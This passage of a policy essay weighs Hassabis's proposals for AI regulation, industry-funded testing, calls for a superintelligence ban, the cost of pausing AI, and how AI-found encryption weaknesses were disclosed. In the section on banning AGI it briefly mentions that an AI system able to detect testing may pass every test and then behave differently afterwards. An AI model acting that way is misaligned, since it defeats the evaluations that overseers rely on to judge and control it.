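In October, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that governments which rush to legislate before they understand a technology will almost inevitably get the rules wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none, 澎湃新闻 reported. This is compatible with his July plan, which starts with voluntary tests and makes them compulsory only after they have worked. Regular updates are meant to keep the rules from becoming outdated, which is what he meant when he asked for "fleet-footed" regulation at Stanford, as McDowell records.

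The schedule for these steps is tight. If the body opens in early 2027 and spends a year on voluntary tests, and Congress then takes another year to pass a law, compulsory testing would begin in 2029, at the late end of Hassabis's October estimate for AGI. Starting with voluntary tests makes sense only if they begin soon and go well.

His claim that wrong rules are worse than none is also too general. A government can repeal a badly designed test, even if it has delayed useful products for years, but nobody could undo a loss of control. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, takes the opposite view in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), that the sooner regulation comes, the better.

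### Would an industry-funded body be too weak?

A regulator that depends on companies for money and expertise may hesitate to stop their products. According to Stan, Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. Hassabis answers that testing takes a lot of computing power and expensive staff, which industry can pay for. He would give independent experts a majority on the board, with the government supervising.

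Such a body can have real power. FINRA, for example, can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. But FINRA's own 2009 review found that it had missed repeated warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. The objection applies much more strongly to the body the companies are now planning, because it lacks the federal oversight that gives FINRA's decisions their force.

Others fear that regulation would be too strong and would protect the largest companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford and small ones can't. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academics whose models fall below the frontier. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, this exemption avoids the problem.

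But the exemption weakens his protection against misuse. The threshold for a frontier model is supposed to rise as AI improves, so a free model released in 2028 with the abilities that worried him in 2026 might count as ordinary and go untested. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would prevent this, but more small developers would then have to have their models tested.

### Whether to build AGI at all

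Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think no standards body can make the race to AGI safe, because they see the race itself as the danger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. Developers train these systems instead of designing them line by line, so they can't determine a system's goals by reading its code. A system that can detect testing may pass every test and behave differently afterwards.

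Company leaders now accept part of this argument. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that humans might be unable to control even a "perfectly aligned" AI, meaning one with the goals its makers intended, if it were far beyond their understanding. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models, and that Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next one by six weeks. The usual reply is that if careful developers stop, reckless ones will take the lead. That is a good argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against a verifiable international agreement. Hassabis has endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

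A ban on superintelligence would not have to end AI research in science, because scientists could keep using narrow tools such as AlphaFold. Hassabis has supported this argument more than most people in his position. Ideally, he would have relied on specialised systems while researchers took longer to develop AGI, and he thinks human experts with good tools could be enough for a golden era. In medicine, AGI's advantage over such tools may be fairly small before 2041, because drugs would still need clinical trials.

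The case for specialised tools is weaker in mathematics, where general-purpose models produced the major results of 2026. It may also be weaker for the hardest part of drug discovery, understanding what causes a disease, because that draws on many fields at once. Specialised tools also reduce only one of the two dangers Hassabis describes, the loss of human control over AI. A program that designs proteins does not act on goals of its own, but a malicious user could still use it to design a toxin.

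### The cost of waiting

Opponents of a pause argue that people will die while they wait for cures. Cancer kills about 10 million people each year. If AI would eventually prevent all these deaths, and pausing AI for a year would delay that by a year, the pause would cause 10 million deaths. With about 8.3 billion people alive, it would on average prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 0.12 percentage points, or about one in 830.

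This threshold is low, but a pause might not meet it. A year's pause would reduce the risk only if researchers used it to make AI safer and rivals didn't use it to catch up. The deaths from cancer are also far more certain than any estimate of the risk from AI. On the same assumptions, a 30-day review would lead to at most about 820,000 deaths, and the threshold would be about 0.01 percentage points. The actual toll would be lower, since scientists could keep using existing models during the review.

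### The weaknesses that AI found in encryption

The first clear example of AI companies withholding major discoveries for safety comes from cryptography. Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. For instance, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but no one has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the result.

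Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had already told the US government. They see no immediate threat to the public, and are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret. Both support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer form of encryption that relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

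VandeHei reports that the US government, which wanted the research kept quiet, also asked the companies to pause it, partly because officials feared China could steal the work. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for such research, seeing significant findings first, and limiting what commercial users of AI can do to find weaknesses.

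Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, accepts restrictions on disclosing discoveries but not on making them. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would leave defenders knowing less while attackers carried on. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, agrees that limits on the search for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed. Goldwasser discloses in her article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this doesn't affect her argument, which depends on how far behind rivals are. If they needed several years to find the same weaknesses, a short pause could help defenders by leaving less for spies to steal.

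Secrecy has already made the danger hard to judge. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three federal bodies said in a joint statement the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the companies named no affected algorithm. Both statements could be true if the weaknesses are serious but slow to exploit, but outside experts can't check that without the details.

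### How open fast science can be

Anthropic handled another discovery much more openly. Its models found a new quantum attack on lattice problems, which involve grids of points in many dimensions and underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. The company shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The discovery prompted 21 specialists to form the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, which advises on how to disclose such findings.

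CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the current standards. Anthropic's attack matters because of how the number of steps it takes grows with n, the size of each part of the lattice. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the number rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The steps in Anthropic's attack grow in roughly the second way, though with enormous overhead that this example leaves out. The current standards keep n at 256 and add more parts instead, so the attack does not break them.

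Because CIRG had the details, it could usefully advise continuing the move to post-quantum systems, choosing the highest practical security level, and combining methods that rely on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to publish which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them, since failed attacks are evidence that a system is safe, and a policy of secrecy would withhold that evidence as well as the details CIRG used.

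The comparison isn't entirely fair, because publishing an impractical attack is much less risky than publishing one that might work on systems in use. But it does suggest that when discovery is fast, it is reasonable to let independent experts examine a dangerous finding early, and then to publish it once people have had time to protect themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for publishing their findings.

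A rule about which research to restrict would be harder to write. CIRG mentions other recent attacks on lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The refutation is pure theory, and a government trying to control every result that might help break codes would have to control a good deal of mathematics.

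Cryptographers were also unusually well prepared. The US standards agency, NIST, ran an open competition for post-quantum methods from 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. In 2022 two researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core, before it was widely used. Companies can now replace vulnerable encryption because that work was public.

Biology has no such replacement ready. If AI found a way to make a virus more dangerous, developing a vaccine might take years, and scientists have never made one for some viruses. Developers might have to keep such a finding secret indefinitely. Experts with clearance could check it, but most biologists could never build on it, even though biology is the field where Hassabis expects AI to do the most good.
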